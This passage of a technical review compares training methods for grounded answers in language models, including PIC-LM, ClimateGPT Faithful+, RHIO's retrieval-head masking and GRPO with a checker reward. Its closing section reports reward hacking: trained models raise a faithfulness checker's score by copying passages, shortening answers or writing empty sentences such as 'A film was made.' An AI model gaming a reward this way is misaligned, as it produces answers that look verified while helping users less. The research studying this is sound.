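| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untrained | 69.1 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 36.7 |
| PIC-LM after SFT only | 81.9 | 11.7 | 87.6 | 57.8 |
| PIC-LM after SFT and DPO | 91.0 | 28.0 | 93.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 82.5 | 13.1 | 74.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 67.7 |

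SFT raised average F1 by 12.8 points. About eight of these came from PopBios-CF, the biographies under the wrong name, where the score rose from 23.7% to 71.7%. On the other five full tasks, SFT added an average of 5.8 points and DPO a further 9.0. SFT seems mainly to have stopped the model from discarding claims that conflict with its memory, while DPO made it follow every kind of list more closely. He et al. didn't deliberately include false claims in the training data, so the improvement on PopBios-CF came from training on ordinary examples.

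Some of PIC-LM's gain over the untrained Llama may come from offsetting the repetition penalty used in testing. The penalty discourages words already in the prompt, and training on claim lists makes those same words more probable.

PIC-LM's average F1 is 8.5 points higher than that of Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times its size. Much of this lead also comes from PopBios-CF. Without it, PIC-LM averages 93.0% and Llama 89.9%. The two models tie at 85.6% on ExpertQA.

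The training also helped on subjects it didn't cover. On 286 biomedical questions from the BioASQ collection, in the partial setting, PIC-LM had a precision of 97.5%, compared with 80.9% for Llama without this training and 88.9% for Ministral, the best of the other 8B models.

### PIC-LM and GPT-4o

| Full task | PIC-LM: F1 | GPT-4o: F1 | PIC-LM: perfect rate | GPT-4o: perfect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
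| EntityBios | 94.1 | 91.9 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| PopBios-P | 96.0 | 94.0 | 36.0 | 27.0 |
| PopBios-CF | 81.0 | 74.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| AskHistorians | 95.1 | 96.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| ELI5 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| ExpertQA | 85.6 | 92.7 | 34.9 | 47.4 |

PIC-LM leads GPT-4o by half a point in average F1 only because of PopBios-CF. Without that task, PIC-LM averages about 93.0% and GPT-4o about 93.7%. There is a good case for keeping the task, because much of PIC-LM's purpose is to follow a source that contradicts the model's memory. But few people need counterfactual biographies, such as one that presents Maxwell as the author of *War and Peace*.

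GPT-4o's lead on the remaining five tasks depends just as much on ExpertQA. If ExpertQA is also excluded, PIC-LM leads again, by 94.8% to 94.0%. PIC-LM's ExpertQA scores vary widely. Their 95% confidence interval, from 81.9% to 89.4%, implies a standard deviation of about 23 points between outputs, compared with about 9 on ELI5, where the lists are about as long. A minority of PIC-LM's ExpertQA answers therefore probably went badly wrong, while most were about as good as its answers to other questions.

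The two models are best regarded as equal in the full setting, because GPT-4o also averaged 91.0% when its prompt included two worked examples. He and colleagues appear to have chosen τ by comparing scores on PIC-Bench itself, which could favour PIC-LM by a few tenths of a point. A tie with GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, is still a strong result for a model that can run on one graphics card.

### The errors that remain

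Even after both stages, 72% of PIC-LM's outputs in the full setting were imperfect. On EntityBios, where the model was given about 50 claims on average, only 8.2% of outputs were perfect, although the mean F1 was 94.1%. A 50-claim biography would score about 94% if it left out three claims and added three unsupported ones. Despite the high average, someone who needs an error-free biography would still have to check all of it.

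Memory still interferes as well: putting the wrong names on the famous people's biographies cost PIC-LM 15 points of F1.

Some unsupported details got through the filter into the training data. In one No Robots example, the preferred answer calls Toni Morrison an American novelist, but none of the six supplied claims gives her nationality. An automatic extractor can easily miss such a small, true addition, and the model then learns from it.

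In the partial setting, DPO raised the mean precision from 87.6% to 93.3% but lowered the perfect rate from 57.8% to 52.9%. GPT-4o's perfect rate was 67.7%. The decline seems to come entirely from XSUM, the short news summaries, because the perfect rate on FACTS Grounding rose from 46.0% to 49.3%, close to GPT-4o's 51.3%. The paper also prints 49.3% for XSUM, but this can't be right, because XSUM has 200 items and its rate must be a multiple of 0.5%. The reported average of 52.9% implies that the XSUM rate was about 56.5%, down from 69.5% after SFT alone.

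Longer summaries would explain how precision could rise while the perfect rate fell. XSUM summaries are supposed to be 20 to 25 words long, and He and colleagues noticed that PIC-LM had trouble keeping to this limit. Its mean precision on XSUM was 96.8%, so if 56.5% of the summaries were perfect, the others averaged about 93%. A summary with one unsupported claim needs about 14 claims to reach 93%, far more than fit into 25 words. For the SFT-only model, the same calculation gives about five claims. DPO therefore seems to have made many summaries much longer, so each error lowered precision less but there were more chances to make one. The likely cause is that the preferred answer is the fuller one in so many of the partial pairs. The SFT-only model is the better choice for short summaries that must contain no unsupported claims.

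### Is it only copying?

ConcatClaims, a control from He and colleagues that only pastes the list of claims, averaged 2.01 out of 5 for following instructions. The untrained Llama averaged 3.75, the SFT-only model 3.87 and PIC-LM 3.92, so PIC-LM clearly does more than paste its list.

These averages slightly understate the harm from training because PopBios-CF pulled down the untrained Llama's average. Llama scored 2.01 on that task, below the 2.31 for a pasted list, because it so often failed to do the task at all. It averaged about 4.00 on the other seven tasks. SFT lowered the grades slightly on most tasks and raised them on PopBios-CF and XSUM. DPO then recovered most of the loss from SFT, but the XSUM grade fell from 3.57 to 3.23, consistent with the problem with length.

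The grades also don't show how closely PIC-LM keeps to the wording of its list. The rubric gives the lowest grade to an answer that merely lists the claims, but a few connecting words may be enough to avoid that grade. Asked for politicians born in Phoenix and given one claim, PIC-LM wrote, "From the given claims, Barry Goldwater is a politician born in Phoenix, Arizona." This is faithful and answers the question, but it does little more than restate the claim. He and colleagues don't report how much the answers overlap with the claims. Measuring this would matter even more if training rewarded supported sentences directly.

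### Which parts of the training mattered

The most original part of the method is how it chooses between the two kinds of pair. He et al. tested this by repeating DPO with different thresholds and with a random choice.

| How the pair was chosen | Full: F1 | Partial: precision | Instruction-following grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the whole list (τ = 0) | 88.5 | 92.8 | 3.78 |
| By score, τ = 0.5 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 3.92 |
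| Always the shorter list (τ = 1) | 85.9 | 90.6 | 3.94 |
| At random | 90.3 | 92.0 | 3.86 |

Mixing the two kinds gave a higher F1 than using either alone, as expected if one kind discourages omissions and the other additions. Choosing the mixture at random instead of by score changed both grounding measures by at most a point. It made slightly more difference to how well the answers followed their instructions.

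He and colleagues also compared the score with the judgements of a large model, GPT-4.1. Among pairs with *z* above 0.5, GPT-4.1 preferred the original answer 80.2% of the time. This gives only limited support without a matching figure for pairs with a low *z*, because GPT-4.1 might prefer the original in most pairs whatever the score. Agreement also fell as the score rose, reaching 71.3% for pairs with *z* above 0.9. A good measure should be most accurate on the clearest cases. He and colleagues suggest that the reference model penalizes some new answers for their style even though their content is fine.

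Surprisingly, partial precision rose from 87.6% after SFT to 92.8% in the run that always kept the whole list, even though its pairs never present the original answer as too long for the prompt. One possible reason is that the preferred answers had all passed the filter, while the rejected ones came unfiltered from the SFT model. Some rejected answers would then contain unsupported claims that the model had added, and DPO would discourage these too.

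When He and colleagues ran SFT on unfiltered examples instead of filtered ones, F1 fell by 2.1 points and partial precision by 4.3. Starting DPO from the original Llama instead of the SFT model lowered F1 by only 0.6 points but precision by 4.3. The SFT model may still have been necessary in that test, because the method uses it to write the second answers.

The exact form of DPO mattered less. Without the division by length, F1 fell to 89.0% and precision to 90.9%. SimPO, a related method that needs no frozen copy of the model, reached an F1 of 90.8% and a precision of 93.3%, about the same as PIC-LM.

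### Answering from retrieved passages

The claims in PIC-Bench are clean and relevant to the answer, but search results also include duplicates and irrelevant material. He et al. tested this messier kind of input on ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. They split the top five Wikipedia passages for each question into claims and measured exact match, the share of expected short answers that appear word for word in the output.

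PIC-LM scored 61.5%, 9.0 points above the untrained Llama's 52.5%. In the abstract, He and colleagues report this as a 17.1% improvement, which is relative to the Llama's score. The best competing method, context-aware decoding, scored 56.2%. It runs the model with and without the passages at every step and favours the words that the passages make more likely, which takes about twice the computation.

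One question was when the Bellagio hotel in Las Vegas was built. Llama gave only the opening date, 15 October 1998. PIC-LM also gave May 1996, when construction began, so it got full marks.

This is evidence of better coverage, but only weak evidence about unsupported claims, because exact match doesn't penalize additions. The models also had to return, word for word, every claim that contained an answer, which suits a model trained on claim lists. When the models received the original passages instead, Llama rose to 57.5% and PIC-LM fell to 59.7%, narrowing the gap to 2.2 points. Much of Llama's disadvantage therefore came from the format. PIC-LM still led slightly on the passages, although it was trained only on lists.

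The threshold τ also involves a trade-off between PIC-Bench and ASQA. The version trained only on whole-list pairs had a lower F1 on PIC-Bench than the version with τ at 0.5, but it averaged 66.6% on ASQA, against 58.3%. Training a model not to add information may make it leave out answers that ASQA rewards.

### Writing up verified claims

A grounded model repeats the errors in its sources, so He and colleagues also tried PIC-LM as the last step in a fact-checking process. Llama 3.3 70B drafts an answer, turns each claim into a question and answers that question five times. A claim is kept if at least three of the five answers agree with it. PIC-LM then writes the final response from the claims that were kept.

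The main test asks for people with a given occupation who were born in a given city. It checks each claim in the response against Google Search results, so it measures factual accuracy instead of grounding. Precision was 65.9% with the untrained Llama 8B as the writer and 86.0% with PIC-LM.

The question about Phoenix politicians shows where the difference comes from. The draft named John McCain, Barry Goldwater and Kyrsten Sinema, but only the claim about Goldwater passed the checks. The untrained 8B model turned that claim into a long, confused paragraph that named McCain again, denied that Goldwater was born in Phoenix and listed people born elsewhere. When the 70B model wrote the response, it added Sandra Day O'Connor, who was born in El Paso. PIC-LM wrote one sentence about Goldwater.

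However, Llama 8B is a weak comparison. Ministral 8B reached 83.7% without special training, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 84.7%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so PIC-LM's lead over these two models may be due to chance. The full process also relies on the 70B model, which does all the drafting and checking.

PIC-LM did better on QAMParI, where each question has many correct answers spread over different sources. Its F1 was 22.6%, compared with 16.7% for the 70B model and 18.6% for SelfCite, an 8B model trained to cite its sources. All three scores are low, partly because the 70B model had to produce the claims from memory.

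Finally, He and colleagues asked for some of the birthplace answers in a particular style, such as humorous or satirical. PIC-LM had the highest factual precision in five of the six styles, between 85.3% and 89.8%. Its answers still contained material from outside the list. In an opinionated answer about Seattle entrepreneurs, it wrote that Paul Allen "possesses great entrepreneurial spirit", although the only verified claim was that he was an entrepreneur born in Seattle. A claim extractor may well skip such a remark as opinion, so the remark would not lower the precision score.

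## Choosing the training examples: ClimateGPT Faithful+ and RHIO

He and colleagues trained PIC-LM only on answers that closely matched their lists of claims. ClimateGPT, a family of models specialised in climate science, was trained without such a filter. Its developers, including the language-technology company AppTek, trained Meta's Llama 2 further on climate papers, reports and news, then ran SFT on a mixture of general and climate-related examples. The 7B model made little use of the passages that a search step retrieved for it. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to about 4% of the SFT examples. They repeated the SFT without those examples and called the new model ClimateGPT Faithful+.

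RHIO, a method from the same year, instead deliberately adds unfaithful answers to the training data. Both changes improved grounding.

### Passages that made little difference

Thulke and colleagues tested the models on 334 open-ended requests, such as questions and writing tasks, kept out of the training data. For each request, the search step picked five 115-token passages from a collection of 756 climate documents. GPT-4o then split each answer into claims and judged whether the passages supported them.

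The passages supported 30% of the claims in ClimateGPT 7B's answers, compared with 48% for Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat model built on the same base. When ClimateGPT answered without seeing the passages, they still supported 25% of its claims, because the answers and passages dealt with the same subject. Supplying the passages therefore added 5 points for ClimateGPT and 23 for Llama 2 Chat.

Some of the gap between the two models may come from their prompts. Llama 2 Chat was instructed to use only information fully grounded in the passages. ClimateGPT ran with its default prompt and received the passages through a special input channel. *ClimateGPT* (2024) reports that the prompt in the largest group of training examples using this channel included an instruction to cite the supplied documents, which is a weaker requirement than using nothing else.

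### Training answers without their evidence

The climate-related examples came from 10 experts and 99 non-experts (Thulke, 2025, *Assessing and Improving ClimateGPT's Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation*). Requests that contain the text to work on, such as a report to summarise, are "closed-ended", and the rest are "open-ended". The developers attached passages to some examples of both kinds to imitate RAG, and called these examples "grounded". Thulke and colleagues scored the training answers the same way they scored the models' answers.

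| Written by | Request | Passages attached | Examples | Mean claims per answer | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts | Mixed | Yes | 74 | 8.6 | 93 |
| Experts | Mixed | Yes | 403 | 13.1 | 52 |
| Non-experts | Closed-ended | No | 1,160 | 10.0 | 90 |
| Non-experts | Closed-ended | Yes | 1,024 | 9.6 | 91 |
| Non-experts | Open-ended | Yes | 2,368 | 19.0 | 43 |
| Non-experts | Open-ended | No | 8,503 | 19.1 | – |

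The largest "grounded" group was the worst. Its answers averaged 19 claims, about 11 of which had no support in the attached passages.

The answers may have been good, but the non-experts had given only the web addresses of their sources. Software later downloaded some of those pages, cut them into pieces and attached the piece that looked most relevant to the answer. It also added up to four paragraphs from unrelated documents, to prepare the model for imperfect search results. The evidence for the 11 or so unsupported claims may have been elsewhere on the page that the piece came from, but SFT still trained the model to write those claims, which it could only get from memory. The experts' answers had a milder form of the same problem, because they had supplied passages only for their most important claims.

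### Training without them

Thulke and colleagues then repeated the SFT with different groups of non-expert examples. Every run also included about 65,000 other examples, mostly general instructions along with the experts' answers. One run took about four hours on four graphics cards.

| Non-expert examples included | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|
| All, as in the original ClimateGPT | 30 |
| Open-ended and closed-ended, without attached passages | 57 |
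| Open-ended only, without attached passages | 49 |
| Closed-ended only, without attached passages | 58 |
| None | 53 |

Removing the examples with attached passages raised the score by 27 points. The answers became only slightly shorter, from 21.1 claims to 19.2, so the number of supported claims per answer rose from about 6 to about 11. The 1,160 closed-ended examples added another 5 to 8 points, although their text is included in the request and they involve no retrieval. A model can evidently learn from ordinary summaries and extracts to rely on a supplied text. The open-ended examples without passages made little difference. Faithful+, which scored 57%, keeps them because Thulke and colleagues expected them to help in other ways.

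Poorly supported answers probably teach a model to ignore its sources, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The removed examples included the 1,024 closed-ended ones with attached passages, all of which were irrelevant by design because the request already contained the right text. The answers in these examples were 91% supported by that text, but they also taught the model that it could ignore attached passages. A run that removed only the 2,368 open-ended examples would have shown how much each group contributed.

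The share of supported claims also rose, from 44% to 58%, on 1,013 other questions about policy documents collected by the organisation Climate Policy Radar. Better grounding also made the answers more accurate. When Thulke and colleagues checked each claim against the whole document collection, retrieval raised the original model's score by 2 points, to 61%, and Faithful+'s by 12, to 69%.

### Compared with other models

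The last column of the table is a kind of perfect rate from a second checker, LettuceDetect, a small model that marks unsupported stretches of text. It gives the share of answers in which LettuceDetect marked nothing. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Parameters | Claims supported, passages withheld | Claims supported, passages supplied | Answers with nothing marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateGPT | 7B | 25 | 30 | 6 |
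| ClimateGPT Faithful+ | 7B | 27 | 57 | 34 |
| ClimateGPT | 70B | 27 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B | 25 | 48 | 18 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70B | 24 | 54 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 24 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70B | 25 | 70 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 33 | 72 | 73 |

Faithful+ scored higher than even the 70B Llama 2 Chat, but 10 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B, which had no climate training. Anyone who only wanted grounded answers about the climate would have done better with the newer general model. Thulke and colleagues attribute Llama 3.1's lead mainly to its fine-tuning. That is plausible, but Llama 3.1 was also pretrained on over seven times as much text as Llama 2, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

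Model size mattered much less than the choice of training examples. The 70B model scored 3 points higher than its small counterpart for Llama 3.1 and 6 points higher for Llama 2 Chat. The two ClimateGPT models, which were trained on the same faulty examples, scored the same.

### Supported, but not always better

One request was about how ocean ecosystems support biodiversity and provide essential services. The original ClimateGPT wrote a fluent paragraph about colourful fish, the darkness of the deep sea and how the ocean carries carbon downwards. Much of it is true, but the retrieved passages supported only 19% of its claims. The Faithful+ answer scored 92%. It starts well, then turns to the cost of restoring oyster reefs and ends with forests and monoculture plantations, because two of the passages discussed them. It also changes "provisioning services", the standard term for goods such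 as food, to "provisional services". The score doesn't measure relevance, so an answer that drifts off topic can still score highly.

In another example, the original model's answer gave 2023 as the scheduled start of the Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, but the passages didn't include the year. Thulke and colleagues concede that some users would find the answer more helpful with the year in it.

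### How far to trust the 57%

Thulke and colleagues tested their GPT-4o checker on 1,367 answers that experts had labelled faithful or unfaithful. It agreed with the experts on 86.7% of the answers overall, but it was right about 93.7% of the faithful answers and only 29.5% of the unfaithful ones. These rates imply that about 11% of the answers were unfaithful, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with the experts 89% of the time. Part of the problem was that an answer passed if more than half of its claims had support. The labels were also noisy, as the team that collected them acknowledges.

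The checker showed the opposite fault when tested on single claims. In Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims paired with evidence, it rejected 99.7% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 20.6% of the supported ones. For example, it rejected the claim that global warming is driving polar bears towards extinction, which human annotators had judged to be supported by evidence that global warming threatens many species, most immediately those on coral reefs, on mountains and in the Arctic.

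The two checkers' results also conflict. LettuceDetect flagged nothing in 73% of GPT-4o's answers, while the claim checker accepted only 72% of GPT-4o's claims. If 73% of the answers were entirely supported, the share of supported claims should be well above 73%, since the remaining answers would surely contain some supported claims. Either LettuceDetect misses many unsupported claims or the claim checker rejects many supported ones, and the Climate-FEVER result suggests that at least the claim checker is wrong in this way.

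Such a strict checker favours answers that stay close to the wording of the passages, as the Faithful+ answer about the ocean does. Some of the 27-point gain may therefore reflect closer wording rather than fewer invented claims. Faithful+ clearly improved, since it scored better with both checkers and on both sets of questions, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Thulke and colleagues call their tests of the checker inconclusive and ask for a proper human evaluation.

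### Heads that copy from the context

RHIO stands for "retrieval heads-induced optimization". An attention head is a component that gives a weight to every earlier token as the model writes each new one, and passes on information from the tokens with high weights. A model has hundreds or thousands of these heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a small share of them are largely responsible for carrying facts from the input to the output.

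To find retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question it could answer only from that sentence. One hidden sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. A head scores a hit when the model writes a token from the sentence while the head's highest attention weight is on that same token in the input. If the sentence has ten tokens and the head scores nine hits, its retrieval score is 0.9. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified.

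They also switched off, or masked, some of the heads. A version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6% on the hidden-sentence test with 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. Without the retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluently but gave wrong answers, such as going to the beach.

*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to paragraph-length answers. On one set of questions, the documents supported about 80% of the sentences Llama 2 7B Chat wrote. Masking 25 retrieval heads lowered this to 59%, and masking 100 lowered it to 36%. Masking 100 other heads lowered it only to 77%, so general damage to the model can't explain the drop.

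Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so 100 is nearly 10% of them, well above the 3% to 6% that meet Wu and colleagues' definition. In the 70B model, 100 heads are about 2%, which may be one reason it lost less, falling from 86% to 51%.

### Making and labelling unfaithful answers

A model with masked heads is a cheap source of unfaithful answers. Earlier methods swapped names or relations in a good answer, which tends to produce incoherent text and covers few kinds of error. Huang and colleagues argue that masking produces the mistakes a model would make anyway. They sorted unfaithful answers by hand into three types, and the proportions were very similar:

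| Type of error | Ordinary model (%) | Masked model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly supported, with the rest made up | 48 | 50 |
| Entirely made up | 40 | 36 |
| Contradicts the documents | 12 | 14 |

The sample seems to have been about 50 answers of each kind, so these differences amount to one or two answers. The three types are also too broad to show that the errors are alike in detail.

The training set has 5,677 questions, each with retrieved documents and two answers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the faithful answer, and the small model being trained, with its top 100 retrieval heads masked, wrote the unfaithful one. During SFT, a special positive token comes before each faithful answer and a negative one before each unfaithful answer. With *x* for the question, *c* for the documents and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ for the two answers, training minimizes

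−log *p*(*y*⁺ | positive token, *x*, *c*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | negative token, *x*, *c*)

Unlike DPO, this trains the model to write both kinds of answer, each after its own token.

When the finished model answers a real question, it runs twice at every step, once with each token. Each run gives every candidate word a score, or logit, which is ℓ⁺ with the positive token and ℓ⁻ with the negative one. The two are combined as

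(1 + α)ℓ⁺ − αℓ⁻

with α set to 0.2, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities.

One training question is about Lake Kariba. The document gives the lake's capacity as 185 cubic kilometres, but the masked model put it at about 180. Suppose the logits for "185" and "180" are 2 and 1 with the positive token, and 1 and 2 with the negative one. The combined score for "185" is 1.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, and for "180" it is 1.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the right number rises from 73% with the positive token alone to 80%. If both runs give the same logits, the probabilities stay the same. The method therefore changes the probabilities only where the model has learned that faithful and unfaithful answers differ, and it takes about twice the computation.

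### GroundBench

Huang and colleagues tested RHIO on GroundBench, a collection of 2,913 questions from five existing datasets. They chose or edited the items so that the documents contain enough information for an answer, so unsupported claims can't be blamed on poor search results. The reference answers are fairly short, averaging between 41 and 135 words depending on the dataset. The 7B version of MiniCheck scores each sentence, and the final score is the average over the five datasets.

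| Model | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52.6 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT on faithful answers only | 73.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, RHIO | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, SFT on faithful answers only | 74.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, RHIO | 83.8 |

Huang and colleagues report all their comparisons as percentages, but some are differences in points and others are relative differences. The "23.28%" gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B is in points. The "12.84%" for the 7B model and "12.59%" for the 13B are relative gains over SFT, each equal to 9.4 points. The 13B model's "1.74%" lead over GPT-4o is also relative and equals 1.4 points. The 7B model and GPT-4o are tied.

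The 23-point gap, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that small models struggle to stay faithful, is more likely due to a problem with the 8B model's answers. On the climate questions, the 8B and 70B models were only 3 points apart. On CLAPNQ, one of the GroundBench datasets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%, far below the 80% of the older and smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. Its answers also shared less than half as much wording with the reference answers as the 70B model's did. A badly matched prompt format could cause this, for instance by making the model continue after finishing its answer.

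The gains from RHIO are better supported because human annotators confirmed them. Two annotators judged 200 answers from four systems and found 87.5% of the RHIO 13B model's statements fully supported, compared with 76.8% after SFT alone, 82.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 86.5% for GPT-4o. The gain over SFT is slightly larger than the one MiniCheck measured. The sample is too small for the one-point lead over GPT-4o to mean much, and GPT-4o's answers were more complete, scoring 4.2 out of 5 against 3.8 for RHIO.

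RHIO does less well on automatic measures of coverage. On questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, the 7B model expressed 47.9% of the reference answer's claims after SFT and 42.1% with RHIO. For the 13B model, the share fell from 47.7% to 42.8%, while GPT-4o reached 59.0%. However, the annotators rated the 13B model as more complete with RHIO (3.8) than with SFT (3.2). They rated a small sample from all five datasets, so both results may be right.

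### Where the gain comes from

Most of the gain comes from the training. Training on the labelled unfaithful answers added 7.1 points for the 7B model and 6.0 for the 13B, and contrasting the two runs added another 2.3 and 3.4. Huang and colleagues also tried other ways to make the unfaithful answers, without the contrast step. For the 7B model, swapping names in the good answers gave 73.4%, hardly better than SFT. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write an unfaithful answer gave 76.4%, and masking gave 80.0%.

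The RHIO paper credits the realism of the errors, but differences in style and general quality are another possible reason. The faithful answers came from a strong 70B model, and the unfaithful ones came from a 7B or 13B model impaired by masking. The model may therefore learn to treat the positive token partly as a cue to write like Llama 3.1 70B. Answers with swapped names keep the style of the original, so they lack this extra contrast. Labelling ordinary, unmasked Llama 2 answers as negative would have been a useful control.

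*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) describes a later experiment with better controls. It used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its normal answers to those it wrote with its retrieval heads masked. The model's average on HELMET, a set of tasks with very long inputs, rose by 2.3 points, and its score for writing with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3 out of 100. The average rose by only 0.8 points when the same number of random other heads were masked instead, and by 1.1 when the rejected answers came from a 3B model. Between a third and a half of the gain therefore seems to come from contrasting good answers with worse ones of any kind, and the rest from the retrieval heads, at least in Llama. In Qwen3 8B, the gains were smaller, and masking random heads worked slightly better at the longest inputs. HELMET also covers much more than grounding, so these proportions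 may not hold for RHIO.

### Remove the bad examples or label them?

Unsupported answers in the training data harmed ClimateGPT but helped RHIO, although both started from Llama 2, because only RHIO's training marked them as unfaithful. ClimateGPT's developers presented them as the right response to the passages, and SFT cannot mark part of an answer as wrong. In RHIO, half of the answers are unfaithful, and each of these is labelled with a token. DPO makes the same distinction by rejecting one answer in each pair, as in PIC-LM's training, where the pairs were made by dropping claims. When Huang and colleagues used their own answers as DPO pairs, the averages were 76.8% for the 7B model and 79.8% for the 13B, higher than with SFT but lower than with the labelled tokens.

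When a dataset already exists, removing examples with unsupported claims is the simpler remedy and requires only a checker, but it also discards good writing. Thulke and colleagues suggest searching for a passage that supports each claim and attaching it. This would have suited ClimateGPT's data well, since the evidence for many of the claims was probably on pages the annotators had already named.

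RHIO could probably benefit from filtering its training answers too. Huang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B's answers as the faithful examples without filtering them. On GroundBench, only 75.9% of that model's sentences were supported according to MiniCheck, and 82.6% of its statements according to the annotators. If its training answers were similar, many claims after the positive token were unsupported. The SFT models, trained only on those answers, scored within 3 points of Llama 3.1 70B.

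## Rewarding supported sentences and the problem of copying

SFT and DPO learn from answers that exist before training starts, so the model can learn any unsupported claims in those answers. GRPO avoids this by rewarding answers that the model writes during training. When Pham and colleagues used GRPO to train small models, rewarding them for the share of sentences that a checker accepted, the reward rose but the answers got worse.

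The experiments used Qwen3.5 9B and 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The training set had 3,689 questions with retrieved passages, 2,850 from ASQA and the rest from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people have marked the errors. The models were prompted to answer in their own words, to use only the passages, and to say so if the passages didn't contain the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck checked each sentence and counted it as supported if the estimated probability of support was at least 50%.

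### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and "authored" otherwise. In sample answers from the untrained Qwen3.5 9B on ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences and 4.2% of the copied ones. On ELI5, where the passages are less helpful and the model has to write more itself, the figures were 23.9% and 3.0%. The gap appeared for every model and every set of questions they sampled.

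Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, of which *n*_c are copied and *n*_a authored. If the checker accepts a share *s*_c of the copied sentences and *s*_a of the authored ones, it accepts *n*_c*s*_c + *n*_a*s*_a sentences in total. Dividing by *n* and writing ρ for the copied share, *n*_c/*n*, gives the reward:

*R* = ρ*s*_c + (1 − ρ)*s*_a = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

As long as *s*_c is higher than *s*_a, every sentence that the model copies instead of writing raises the reward. If the passages support 90% of the model's own sentences (*s*_a) and 98% of the copied ones (*s*_c), the reward for an answer with a copied share of 0.39 is 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.08 = 0.931. Increasing the copied share to 0.73 raises the reward to 0.958, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

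The effect doesn't depend on the exact cutoff between copied and authored sentences. Among authored sentences, the checker accepted 74.8% of the third that least resembled any passage sentence and 91.4% of the third that most resembled one. The effect also appears before training. For every model, when Pham and colleagues took the highest-scoring of eight answers to each question, those answers contained more copied text than average.

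### What the models learned

The table shows how Qwen3.5 9B performs on ASQA after different kinds of training. All figures except length are on a scale of 0 to 100. "Copied" is the share of words in copied runs. "Empty" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts as supported by the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

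| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied | Refusals | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

After training with plain GRPO, the model earned a nearly perfect reward with answers of about 14 words, most of them copied. Four in five answers contained no authored sentence. The share of expected answers found (exact match) fell by 18 points.

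Copying can't account for the whole rise in the reward. At the untrained model's rates, an answer made up entirely of copied sentences would score 95.8 on average, three points below the trained model. The model must also have learned which sentences were most likely to be supported and dropped the rest, since a reward for precision alone favours short answers.

Llama 3.1 8B raised the reward in a different way. Its answers shrank to under eight words and contained almost no copied text. The most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which the checker accepted for almost any question about a film or a song. The reward reached 99.8, while exact match fell to 0.5.

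Training with DPO, using the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one, also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues chose pairs in which both answers copied about equally, the copied share still rose, but only from 38.8% to 44.9%.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had earlier seen the same behaviour with a different reward, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. They first rewarded models only for correct short answers to questions about a passage. The models tended to copy fragments of the passage and lost the ability to write long answers. Si and colleagues then had the model write both a long and a short answer. To score the long one, they gave it to the model in place of the passage and checked whether the model could still find the correct short answer. A long answer that contains the right fact can therefore earn the full reward even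 if it surrounds that fact with invented details. They report a 22.6% higher overall score for Llama 3 8B on eleven tasks, only three of which involve long answers.

### Two penalties that moved the problem

A common defence against this kind of exploitation is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those it had before training. In the experiment with Qwen3.5 9B, the penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues tried only GRPO's default penalty strength. They argue that no other strength would solve the problem, because a stronger penalty holds back every change that raises the reward, including real improvements in grounding.

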